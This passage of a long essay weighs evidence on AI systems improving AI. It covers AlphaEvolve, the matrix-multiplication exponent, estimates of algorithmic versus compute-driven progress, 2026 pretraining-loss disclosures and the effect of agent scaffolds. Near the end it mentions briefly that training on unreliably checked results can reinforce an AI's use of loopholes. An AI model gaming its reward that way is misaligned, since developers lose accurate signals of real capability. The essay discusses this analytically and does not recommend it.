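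These savings are in working systems, not only on benchmarks, and 0.7% of Google's computing is worth a great deal of money. But they are weak as feedback. Amdahl's law explains why speeding up one routine by 23% cut training time by only 1%. The routine must have taken only about 5% of training time, so even eliminating it would have saved no more than that. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a 1% gain equals a little over three days of ordinary progress. The loop is also slow, because each cycle includes training a new model. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said the loop takes months.

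AlphaEvolve also found a new way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The usual method for two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice reduces the 4-by-4 case to 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48, as the essay *Strassen, minus one* recounts.

The saving grows with size because a programmer can apply the method repeatedly, treating a large matrix as a 4-by-4 grid of blocks and each block as another grid. A matrix with 4,096 rows has six levels, so the new method takes (48/49)⁶, or about 88%, as many multiplications as Strassen's. But it also requires more additions and more movement of data, so 12% fewer multiplications does not necessarily make the computation 12% faster.

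### What an exponent of 9/4 means for speed

Mathematicians describe the best possible method for multiplying very large n × n matrices by its exponent. An exponent of 3 means that doubling n takes 8 times as much work, while an exponent of 2 means it takes 4 times as much. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. Many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2.

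Mathematicians had slowly lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication toward 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported a new record that also reached the limit of a method they had used for decades. By 2024 the exponent stood at about 2.371. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable over the complex numbers, and mathematicians soon re-proved it and extended it to other kinds of numbers. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that nothing lower is possible, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes both results and the formal version for the proof checker Lean. The drop from 2.371 is a good example of an insight because it came from a new idea rather than from refining old ones.

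The table shows how much the exponent alone would matter.

| Exponent | Operations for 1,000 rows | Operations for 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the usual method) | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| 2.81 (Strassen) | 264 million | 170 billion |
| 2.371 (record in 2024) | 13 million | 3 billion |
| 2.25 (the best possible) | 5.6 million | 1 billion |

No computer will get these speedups, because the exponent leaves out the constant factor. If a method takes C × n^2.25 operations, it beats the usual one only when n^0.75 is larger than C. If C were a million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the matrices would need more than 100 million rows, and storing one of them at two bytes per entry would take 20 petabytes. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives the method explicitly, but an explicit method can still have an enormous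 constant. The methods behind the earlier records were also useless in practice for this reason. AI chips also have circuits designed for the usual method, and they often spend more time moving numbers than multiplying them. Maier concludes that the result would not change practical computing.

The lower bound, unlike the upper one, applies at every size. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, no matter how many additions are used. For 10,000 rows that is 500 million, so neither a person nor an AI can find an exact method of this kind that cuts the number of multiplications by more than a factor of 2,000. An AI could still make neural networks much faster by finding designs that need fewer or smaller multiplications, or that work with approximate answers.

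## Where the gains in deep learning came from

The programs that rewrote their own scaffolds got most of their ability from the language models inside them, which they could not change. Those models have improved enormously since 2012, and people made nearly all of the improvements. A skeptic can argue that this progress was familiar too, since engineers bought more chips and collected more text but kept much the same method. Researchers have tried to measure how far that is true.

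### Cyc and the bitter lesson

In December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about an early version of this question, using the example of Cyc, Lenat's collection of hand-entered facts. Hanson defended Lenat in his post "I Heart CYC". He thought AI researchers overrated architecture, the general design of a mind, and were too ready to start every project from scratch. He expected that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's facts and translate them into their own formats. Yudkowsky doubted that Cyc held much to import. He thought its entries were labels that meant something only to the people who typed them, and that a well-designed mind would learn such things for itself.

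This affected how they expected AI to grow. If knowledge matters most, AI would grow like Hanson's economy, because knowledge accumulates slowly and many projects can share it. A better design, by contrast, could put one project far ahead.

Later evidence from language models supports part of each view. The models need a vast amount of knowledge, as Lenat and Hanson said, but they acquire it through a general learning method, as Yudkowsky expected of a well-designed mind.

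The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a different conclusion in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped at first and then stopped helping. Simpler methods that could use far more computing power eventually overtook theirs. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that keep improving as computers get cheaper. The lesson was bitter because the researchers' cleverness had mattered less than the falling price of computation.

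Sutton did not say that method was irrelevant, so his point supports the skeptics less than it may seem to. A bad method can waste any amount of compute. Finding out how much method and compute each contributed requires separating their effects.

### How to separate compute from algorithms

Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and it falls in a regular way as developers train larger networks on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described it with this equation:

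L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) added the year to this equation, so that a later model can behave as if it had more weights and had been trained on more text than it was. They fitted the equation to hundreds of published models and used it to estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one.

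A simplified example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^−0.1, where C is the compute used in training. Ten times the compute then reduces it by about 21%. An old model has a loss of 1.0 above the floor. Three years later, a new model that took ten times the compute has a loss of 0.7 above the floor. To get to 0.7 with the old method, the developers would have needed

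(1 / 0.7)^10 ≈ 35 times the compute

They used ten times as much compute, so the remaining factor of about 3.5 counts as algorithmic progress, or roughly a factor of 1.5 per year. Because these factors multiply, researchers compare their logarithms, and by that measure compute supplied about 65% of the improvement.

The 3.5 is whatever compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues point out that economists estimate technological progress the same way, as the growth left after accounting for labor and capital. The 3.5 therefore includes the effects of better data, better code and errors in the compute figures.

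Earlier comparisons were cruder. In 2013 Katja Grace looked at chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem solving, and found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, as Hernandez and Brown (2020) recount in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would give about an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

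For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. Between 2012 and 2023, this made training about 22,000 times as efficient, while the compute that developers used rose about ten-million-fold. Measured in logarithms, compute therefore supplied a little over 60% of the combined growth. But the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over ten years corresponds to efficiency gains of about 100-million-fold and about 340-fold, respectively.

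The estimates may also be biased, because the laboratories with the best methods tend to train the largest models, which makes it hard to tell whether the methods or the size of the models helped. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress about tenfold.

### Two changes that pay off at scale

Even a good estimate of the leftover does not identify the discoveries behind it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them by replacing a small transformer's modern components with older ones and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the components were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from the transformer design itself, gave a factor of 21.7, but measuring the changes together gave only 7.9.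 Adding other researchers' estimates for innovations the team had not tested brought the total to about 76, far below the estimated 22,000.

They then repeated the comparison at several network sizes, up to 29 million weights. The transformer's main pre-2017 rival was a network called an LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and carries a compressed summary forward. A transformer can look back directly at any earlier piece of text within its input limit. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

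The gap grows each year as developers use more compute, even if nobody improves the transformer, because its loss falls along a steeper curve. Suppose the exponent in the earlier example is 0.10 for a new design and 0.08 for an old one, and the two designs start out equal. After developers increase the new design's compute a thousandfold, the old one needs 5.6 times as much compute as the new one to match it. After a millionfold increase, it needs about 32 times as much.

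The other change that depended on scale was in how to divide compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the network larger. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the network and the amount of training text should grow equally. The two rules work about equally well for small models, which Kaplan's team had used in its experiments, but Hoffmann's rule works better for large ones.

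Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to a typical large training run of 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of network size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| The other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

Two ideas account for 88% of the explained gain, and both would have helped much less on small computers. For a training run of 10^16 arithmetic operations, which is tiny by current standards, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law over the same period. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold every year. Some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from a couple of old discoveries that became more useful as computers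 grew.

The measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of improvement relative to those is zero.

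These results depend on a very long extrapolation, because the largest LSTM in the experiments had 20.5 million weights and the figure of 352 applies to training runs far larger than any the researchers did. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the assumed difference between the curves is 25% larger or smaller. But engineers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is also 6.5 times as large as the total here. The difference could come from data, many small improvements, or errors in either study.

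This is bad news for an AI confined to a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms increase ability only when there is enough training compute to use them. An automated laboratory could then greatly improve its algorithms but gain little until new chips arrived. It might also miss the improvement, since Gundlach and colleagues note that an idea of this kind can look unimpressive, or harmful, in a small experiment.

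Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such algorithms make a software-driven explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small. He argues that when a company compares its latest method with the one it used a few months ago, at nearly the same scale, very little of the measured gain comes from scale alone. If the company still measures rapid progress, that progress is mostly real. The argument is reasonable, but Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data. It also doesn't help with historical estimates that span a decade, where the problem is largest.

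### Smaller training runs and better data

In December 2026, Anthropic supplied some evidence that progress does not depend entirely on larger training runs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that these included models that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. If compute had grown 4.1-fold a year from there, a comparable model three years later would have taken about 1.4 × 10^27, about 14 times McCandlish's figure.

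The disclosure covers only most of the models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded the limit. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, says that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in ability, so a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, AI-generated data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A company can therefore need many more chips even if its final training runs stop growing.

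Some of what counts as algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data, but they cite a large comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. The makers of one newer collection claim a tenfold gain. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author made a stronger claim in the title of their September 2026 article, "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data". Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also expects gains from unglamorous work such as deciding how much computer code to include.

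Nobody has a good estimate of the total. Losses measured on different collections of text cannot be compared, and leading laboratories now need so much text that they may have to accept some of lower quality. If data turned out to explain most of the remaining gains, Hanson would have the stronger side of the old argument about knowledge and architecture, because training a model on better text amounts to giving it a better education, and civilizations have always improved education without redesigning the brain.

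### The acceleration of 2026

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regards this stage as the source of the models' intelligence and argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other methods only harness what it produces. He published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same code from the company's own software, which the models had not trained on.

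The measure is log-perplexity, which is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 50% contributes about 0.69 and a probability of 25% about 1.39, so lower is better. The table converts some of OpenAI's figures back into a typical probability, the geometric mean. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the others from 机器之心.

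| Model | Year | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

These steps look small, yet Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The evaluation organization METR fitted two straight lines to the data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, give a fall of about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and about 0.156 per year after that, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and METR later gave a range of four to ten. Under an ordinary scaling law, the fall should have slowed unless compute was growing faster and faster.

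Part of the change could come from the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspected, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) doubts that this explains the curve, but notes that GPT-4o and later models divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and that the figures may not correct for the difference. This would affect comparisons with the oldest models much more than the sharp fall within 2026.

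A more serious alternative is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, along with the larger computers it had acquired in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described that spring's model as two years of research coming to fruition together. If the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra had been spread evenly over time, the loss would have fallen by about 0.04 per year. That is roughly double METR's rate for the slow period and about a quarter of its rate for 2026, and there would be no sudden change to explain.

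Anthropic's figures provide a check on this from a company with a different history. Kaplan (2026) published them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to Pachocki. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and then to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The pace rose from about 0.018 per year in the earlier period to 0.031 in the later one, a factor of 1.7. The two companies used different test data, so only the change in pace is comparable. The Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR also sees a milder acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and attributes some of the difference to OpenAI's flat years before 2026.

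Catching up therefore probably explains a good part of OpenAI's sevenfold figure, but not the speedup at Anthropic. Results from 2027 could help distinguish the two explanations, because a company that has caught up should slow down again unless it has a permanently faster way of finding improvements.

It is harder to say whether the recent gains came from inputs or from methods. OpenAI published dates but not training compute. Raschka asked for the same chart with training compute along the bottom, which would answer the question. Outsiders cannot work it out from the loss alone, because they do not know the floor. With the exponent of 0.1 from the worked example, the fall from 0.904 to 0.761 is equivalent to using about 6 times the compute if the floor is zero, and about 79 times if the floor is 0.5. OpenAI could easily have achieved a 6-fold increase with new computers, but a 79-fold increase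 would probably have required much better methods as well.

A faster fall in loss also does not mean that the finished models are improving seven times as fast. Techkoll reports that neither METR's index of ability nor Epoch AI's shows a break at the same time. METR suspects this is partly because models also differ in how well they use the text they generate while working on a problem. Training after pretraining can also raise ability greatly while barely changing loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

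Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, like the one AI had just brought to mathematics. This implies that those advances had not yet happened, so the fall in 2026 is weak evidence of what AI researchers can do on their own.

### What the compute paid for

Skeptics conclude that the gains came mainly from scale. Compute supplied more than half of the progress in the long series, and most of the algorithmic share came from ideas that need large computers to be useful. On this view, an AI building a better successor must wait for chip factories and power plants, much as Intel's engineers had to wait for the factory. The feedback loop then runs through the whole economy, as Hanson expected, and no single program can bypass the economy very quickly.

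The same numbers can also be read as evidence of better minds rather than better tools. A larger training run produces a different set of weights, and so a different mind, whereas a faster processor only runs the old network more quickly. Sutton himself argued that the contents of minds are too complicated for people to design, so researchers should build only the methods that can discover them. Training is such a method, and it uses compute to search. A search that needs a lot of compute can still produce a new mind, just as natural selection produced the human brain after hundreds of millions of years and countless animals.

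This second reading better describes what happened inside the models. It also fits the largest item in the table, since replacing the LSTM with the transformer changed the design of the network itself. The strong form of the skeptics' claim, that deep learning improved without any redesign of thinking, is wrong.

These gains do not show that deep learning has been doing what Yudkowsky described, because the process that redesigned these minds stayed largely outside them. People chose the network designs, and in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a better rule for adjusting the weights gave less than a twofold gain. Training has so far been much more like natural selection than like an AI installing a better memory in itself, because a fairly stable procedure produces very different minds as it gets more resources.

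On both readings, an AI working on its own successor also needs compute, so a fixed stock of chips limits how many redesigns it can carry out. It can get past that limit only by reducing the compute each redesign takes. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the cost of the final training run has been falling fast, while Kaplan's remark about experiments suggests that much of the cost has moved to the search for better methods.

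## How much of an AI's ability lies in its tools

Training a new model is expensive, but developers can also improve a finished one without changing its weights, by giving it a better prompt, a search engine or a place to run code. Researchers can therefore test the effect of removing a tool more cleanly than they can with people. They can run the same weights with and without the tool, and neither run affects the other, whereas a student who has just lost her chatbot may be tired or annoyed.

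### One request from start to finish

Suppose an accountant asks an AI agent how many euros her company owes its staff in allowances for 214 trips to Norway. She attaches a spreadsheet of the trips. The daily allowance is somewhere in the company's 600-page handbook.

The scaffold sends the model her question, some general instructions and a list of tools. A language model only produces text, so it cannot open the spreadsheet or visit a website by itself. It writes a tool call, which is short text in a fixed format that names a tool and its input. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a tool call.

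The model finds the allowance through retrieval. The company's software has already split the handbook into passages and turned each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It turns the model's query into a list as well and returns the passages whose lists are closest to it. One of them sets the allowance at 930 kroner a day, and half that for travel days.

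Any exchange rate the model learned in training is out of date, so the model writes a search query. The search tool returns page titles and extracts, the model picks the central bank's page, and the scaffold fetches it. The rate is 0.085 euros per krone.

Finally, the model writes a short program to count the days in the spreadsheet. A code interpreter runs it and returns the output, or an error message that the model can use to fix the program. There are 786 full days and 428 travel days, which together count as 1,000 full days for payment, so the company owes 930,000 kroner, or €79,050.

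Without retrieval, the model would have had to guess the allowance, and without the interpreter it might have made a mistake somewhere in the 214 rows. But the model chose what to look up and identified the right passage.

### Early measurements

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, tested how much looked-up text can replace what a network stores in its weights. Their network, RETRO, divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it finds similar passages in a database of about 2 trillion tokens and uses them, along with the text that followed them, to predict the next chunk.

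RETRO, a language model that retrieves passages from a database, predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with a twenty-fifth as many weights. Retrieval helped about as much as making the network ten times larger, and the benefit stayed about the same for networks of 150 million to 7 billion weights. With retrieval switched off, RETRO did only slightly worse than an ordinary network. So a database could store much of the factual knowledge otherwise held in the weights, but the ability to read it still had to come from the weights. Some of the gain came from copying passages that overlapped with the test.

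Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared tools and other additions to AI models by estimating how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. For example, Toolformer was a small model that its developers trained a little further to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken 20 times as much compute to train, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. On those questions, the tools therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

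| Addition | Equivalent increase in training compute | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | More than 20 times, on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser | More than 13 times, on one set of questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step prompting | More than 9 times, on many tests | None | 10 times |
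| Agent with memory and subtasks | More than 10 times, on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | More than 26 times, on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the additions improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so a fivefold increase takes about 14 months. The additions usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. They relied on other researchers' tests of each addition, often on tasks that suited it, while extra training compute tends to help with nearly everything.

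### Recent models with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. R&D World (2026) compiled scores on it, drawing on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The last column shows each model's gain from tools divided by the share of questions it missed without them.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of missed questions |
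|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

Tools seem to help the stronger models less, but partly because those models have fewer mistakes left to correct, so a comparison between models is more informative. Mythos 5 without any tools scored higher than Opus 4.8 with all of them, which means better weights raised the score slightly more than a full set of tools did.

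According to a summary page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Mythos Preview "with tools" could run code as well as search the web, and could work through up to 3 million tokens. Its history was condensed every 50,000 tokens. Some of its gain may have come from having more room to work, not just from looking things up. The testers blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had evidently found it on such a site.

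Extra copies of a model can help too. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, a team of Mythos 5 agents scored 93.3% and a single agent 88.0%. A team of Opus 4.8 agents scored 88.5% and a single agent 84.3%, so the stronger model gained more on this test.

### Different scaffolds around the same model

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyzes public results on SWE-bench, the collection of real software faults. It finds that the gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds had a median of 15.6 points, compared with 12.0 for the gap between the best and worst models in a given scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from 34% to 63% of the problems across nine scaffolds. However, different teams built these systems, so some of the gap may reflect how much work each team put in. Even repeat entries with the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points.

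A more controlled comparison, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), found almost no difference between scaffolds in how long a task, measured in human working time, an agent can complete. METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model act, see the result and act again. Anthropic's Claude Code adds elaborate prompts, to-do lists and helper agents. When METR repeatedly resampled its results for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat another METR scaffold in only 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR adds that companies design these products for people who check on the agent as it works, which nobody did in its tests.

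These findings are compatible if most of the benefit comes from a basic loop with well-designed tools. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, concludes that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen commands can do nearly as well as a full-featured one. But *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total score.

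The choice of scaffold may affect an agent's token use more than its success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 points across scaffolds, but some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. An AI laboratory with a more efficient scaffold could run more research agents on the same chips.

### A model that forgets its own reasoning

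One of the largest recent gaps came from changing how much of its earlier work a model could see, which added no tool in the ordinary sense. ARC-AGI-3, from a series of tests devised by Chollet, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and players score higher if they need fewer moves. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only brief notes. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

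ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison for a later model at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With notes only, Astra usually did better when it thought harder about each move. When it could build on its earlier reasoning, the effort level hardly mattered. The gap between the two setups has persisted in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with notes only and 100% when it could build on its earlier reasoning, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

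The saved reasoning is text outside the weights, but the model wrote it, and OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. Removing it is more like giving a person amnesia after every move than like taking away her calculator. The test shows that Astra needs this record, but the record alone doesn't explain its ability. A similar change raised the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol's score to only 38.3%, though on a different set of games.

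### How a prompting trick entered the weights

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that a language model solved far more school mathematics problems when the prompt included a few examples with the working written out. The score of their largest model rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The model itself had not changed, so this was a tool improvement.

The same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues, who later made the Self-Taught Optimizer, used this trick to produce training data. In their Self-Taught Reasoner, a model wrote out its reasoning for questions with known answers. When it got a question wrong, the researchers showed it the answer and asked it for reasoning that led there. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it and repeated the process with the improved model.

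On a test of common sense, the original model scored 36.6% with step-by-step prompting. Training it on the answers alone raised the score to 60.0%, while training it on its own reasoning raised it to 72.5%. The 12.5-point difference between the two training methods is the best measure of what the reasoning added. The gains eventually leveled off, so this loop of self-training did not sustain itself.

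In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that learned to reason this way mainly from rewards for correct answers. During training, its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek then trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by its larger models.

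Tool use also moved from prompting into training. Early agents called tools because their prompts showed them how. Toolformer had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, kept the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict, and trained the model on those. By 2026 OpenAI was training its models to reason before tool calls in setups like those its products use.

For example, suppose the scaffold of the accountant's agent tells the model to read the company's policy before calculating anything. A developer runs the agent on thousands of expense questions with known answers and keeps the successful transcripts, most of which begin with the model reading the policy. Training on these transcripts adjusts the weights so that the next model is more likely to read the policy first, even without the instruction. Engineers can then replace the instruction with a more advanced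 one, and the improved agent's successes become training data for the model after that.

An improvement to the tool has now become an improvement to the optimizer. The new model may also apply the habit elsewhere, for example by reading a laboratory's safety rules before planning an experiment. Abacus users similarly absorb their tool, but nobody can copy their training into another brain.

This route has limits. The developer needs a reliable way to recognize good results, or training will reinforce mistakes and the use of loopholes. The agent must also succeed sometimes, or there will be no successful attempts to train on. Even then, the agent improves only after a training run.

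Some information is also better left outside the model. Exchange rates change daily, so it is more useful for a model to learn to look them up than to memorize one. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned without human games, shows how much of a tool's contribution training can move into a model and how much may stay in the tool. Its network suggested moves, a search program explored their consequences and found better ones, and training made the network imitate the search. The improved network then made the search stronger. The finished program had a rating of 5,185 Elo points. Without search, the network alone had 3,055, close to the 3,144 of an earlier program that used search to beat a professional player in 2015. Training had moved much of what the search discovered into the network, but searching during the game still added more than 2,000 points.

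### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

If useful habits keep moving into the weights, newer models should need simpler scaffolds, and some do. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Fable 5 finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, whereas earlier models needed extra tools and data such as maps. Anthropic's engineers found that Opus 4.5 no longer needed the resets they had built for Sonnet 4.5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes Fable 5's criticism of its own instructions: "Prompt length is a measurement of training failure." The line describes the idea well, though a model's opinion is weak evidence.

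In the survey of agent systems, GPT-4o's scores on fixing software faults ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The difference between the models is much smaller when measured by failures, since the best scaffold left 20% fewer problems unsolved than the worst for GPT-4o and 16% fewer for the Claude models.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that more capable models did not depend less on their scaffolds, contrary to his prediction. He ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web research and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffolds, at 28 points, compared with 22 for the less capable Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14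 points if those runs count as failures.

Starace's simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the others, which may explain part of the gap. More importantly, he switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money. The scaffolds that did best with Opus made it plan before acting, so they may have replaced planning that it had already been trained to do.

As models improve, their need for a scaffold may also rise before it falls. Davidson and colleagues note that many additions work only once a model is large enough. A weak model cannot follow a complicated plan, a better one can follow a plan someone else has laid out, and a still better one can make its own. This would explain why Opus gained so much from structure, though its successors may not. But even a clever model will still need a scaffold that supplies information it cannot otherwise get, such as the company's handbook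 or a record of its own earlier reasoning.

### A boundary that moves

One could conclude that the distinction between mind and tool fails for AI. Step-by-step reasoning came from the prompt in 2022 and from the weights by 2024, and it served much the same purpose in both cases. Astra's saved reasoning is hard to classify as mind or tool even at a single moment. Chollet's remark that "we are our tools" seems to fit such systems better than it fits people.

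But the researchers in these experiments could all say which weights they held fixed and what they changed around them. Moving an ability from the tools into the weights also takes a definite event, a training run with a date and a cost. Before that run, a better prompt helps only where somebody uses it. Afterward, every copy of the new model has the habit that the prompt used to produce, including any copies that work on the next scaffold or training method. It therefore makes more sense to say that the distinction between tools and mind holds at any given moment, though abilities can move from one to the other.

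This weakens the skeptics' argument that AI will progress slowly because it is only getting better tools. Tool improvements can accumulate quickly between training runs, and the next run can build many of them into the model at once. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how much each new model improves the scaffolds that produce its successor's training data. The Self-Taught Reasoner leveled off after a few rounds, while AlphaGo Zero, which could play unlimited games with clear winners, kept improving for weeks.

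## What AI laboratories report about AI improving AI
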